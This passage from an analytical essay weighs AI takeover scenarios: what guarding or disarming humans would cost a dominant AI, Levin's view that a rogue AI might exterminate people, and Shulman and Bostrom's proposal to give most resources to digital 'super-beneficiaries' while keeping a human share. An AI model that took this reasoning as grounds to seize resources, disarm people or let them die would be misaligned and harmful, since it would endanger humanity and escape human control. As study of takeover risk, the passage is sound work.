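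Guards could reduce d. A commenter under Soares's post says that several superintelligent AI police for every human would not take much more energy than the human. The earlier figures support this for guards of modest intelligence. Ten guards per person, each running on present chips with enough computing power to match a brain, would need about 3.5×10⁻¹³ of the Sun's light. That is slightly more than it would take to feed everyone, and less than a thousandth of the light that reaches the Earth. Christiano similarly thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep humanity's chance of seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion.

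The AI could also take away what people would need to build a rival, such as chip factories and large data centers. Killing everyone is most useful to an AI that is too weak to do this reliably. So people mainly threaten an AI while it is trying to become dominant or while its position is insecure. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover is conflict among AIs, because moving a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of resources.

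In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin thinks Greenblatt neglects how people would respond. He expects that if an AI's industry began to boil the oceans, people would fight desperately. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die and the rest to survive, the AI would have to care enough about people to disarm them in a way that takes more resources than extermination, but too little to avoid killing billions as a side effect. Levin compares this to fatal airliner accidents. About half kill everyone aboard, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share.

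He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as carefully as these arguments assume. He says that when current AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory or malicious persona, and that such an AI might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

If AIs took over, Levin expects that about 89 percent of people would die. Greenblatt expects about 50 percent, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. Levin's objection is strongest for an AI that people can still resist. A dominant intelligence could disarm people before the oceans warmed, and wouldn't have to kill them to win. The airliner comparison is also loose, as he admits, since wars often kill a large part of a population without killing all of it.

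### Giving new minds nearly everything

Even an AI that wanted to do good might have a reason to let people die. Shulman and Bostrom describe "super-beneficiaries", minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. A digital mind might need far less energy than a person, think thousands of times faster, and feel pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom say that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, humans should then hand over everything and perish once they are no longer useful.

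This is the efficiency argument with well-being as the output, and it would appeal more to a kind intelligence than to an indifferent one. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend acting on it. They compare three ways of dividing resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. By utilitarian standards, the third option is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary humans may also find it more than 90 percent as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

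One ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would give each of 8 billion people nearly 5 trillion watts, about a quarter of the power that all of humanity uses now. The total is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so giving it to people would go far beyond sparing them.

Whether people would be more than 90 percent as satisfied depends on how much they value further wealth. If every doubling of their power supply improved their lives by the same amount, 0.01 percent of the Sun's output would give them about 70 percent of the improvement that the whole output would, because it is about 31 doublings from today's level and the whole is about 44. If they were dividing 10²² stars, 0.01 percent would give them almost 90 percent of the improvement. Someone whose wants could be satisfied completely would lose even less with the smaller share.

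*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways in which digital minds might outweigh humans. They define a super-beneficiary as a single mind that benefits more from resources than a human does, but one of their reasons for expecting such minds is that digital minds could be very numerous. The objection is fair, but the proposed division works whether digital minds outweigh humans individually or through their numbers, because it limits the total share that goes to digital minds.

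Making the division last would be harder. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary principles of equality could undo it. Suppose a government paid everyone, including digital minds, the same basic income. A million digital minds that doubled in number every month would pass a trillion in 20 months and outnumber humans by more than 100 to 1. With a fixed budget, each payment would fall to less than 1 percent of its original level. The digital minds could also vote to take what humans had left.

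Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest limits on copying, such as quotas or a requirement that anyone who creates a mind first set aside enough money to support it. Someone who copied themselves might have to share a single vote with the copies. Shulman and Bostrom think such rules could be fair if we would accept them for humans who could reproduce as quickly. They apply the principle that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence.

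The arrangement would also need powerful defenders. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the human share and will design their successors to want the same. They compare this to how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They recognize that it may be wrong to engineer minds to consent, but note that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences. A digital mind might also respect human interests without inner conflict, which would be harder to ensure in an engineered child.

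Much of the appeal of this compromise comes from making it early, while both sides could still lose everything. A dominant intelligence could refuse without risk, and no court or majority could make it honor the 0.01 percent. Humans would have to secure their share beforehand, by making sure that whichever agent became dominant wanted them to keep it.
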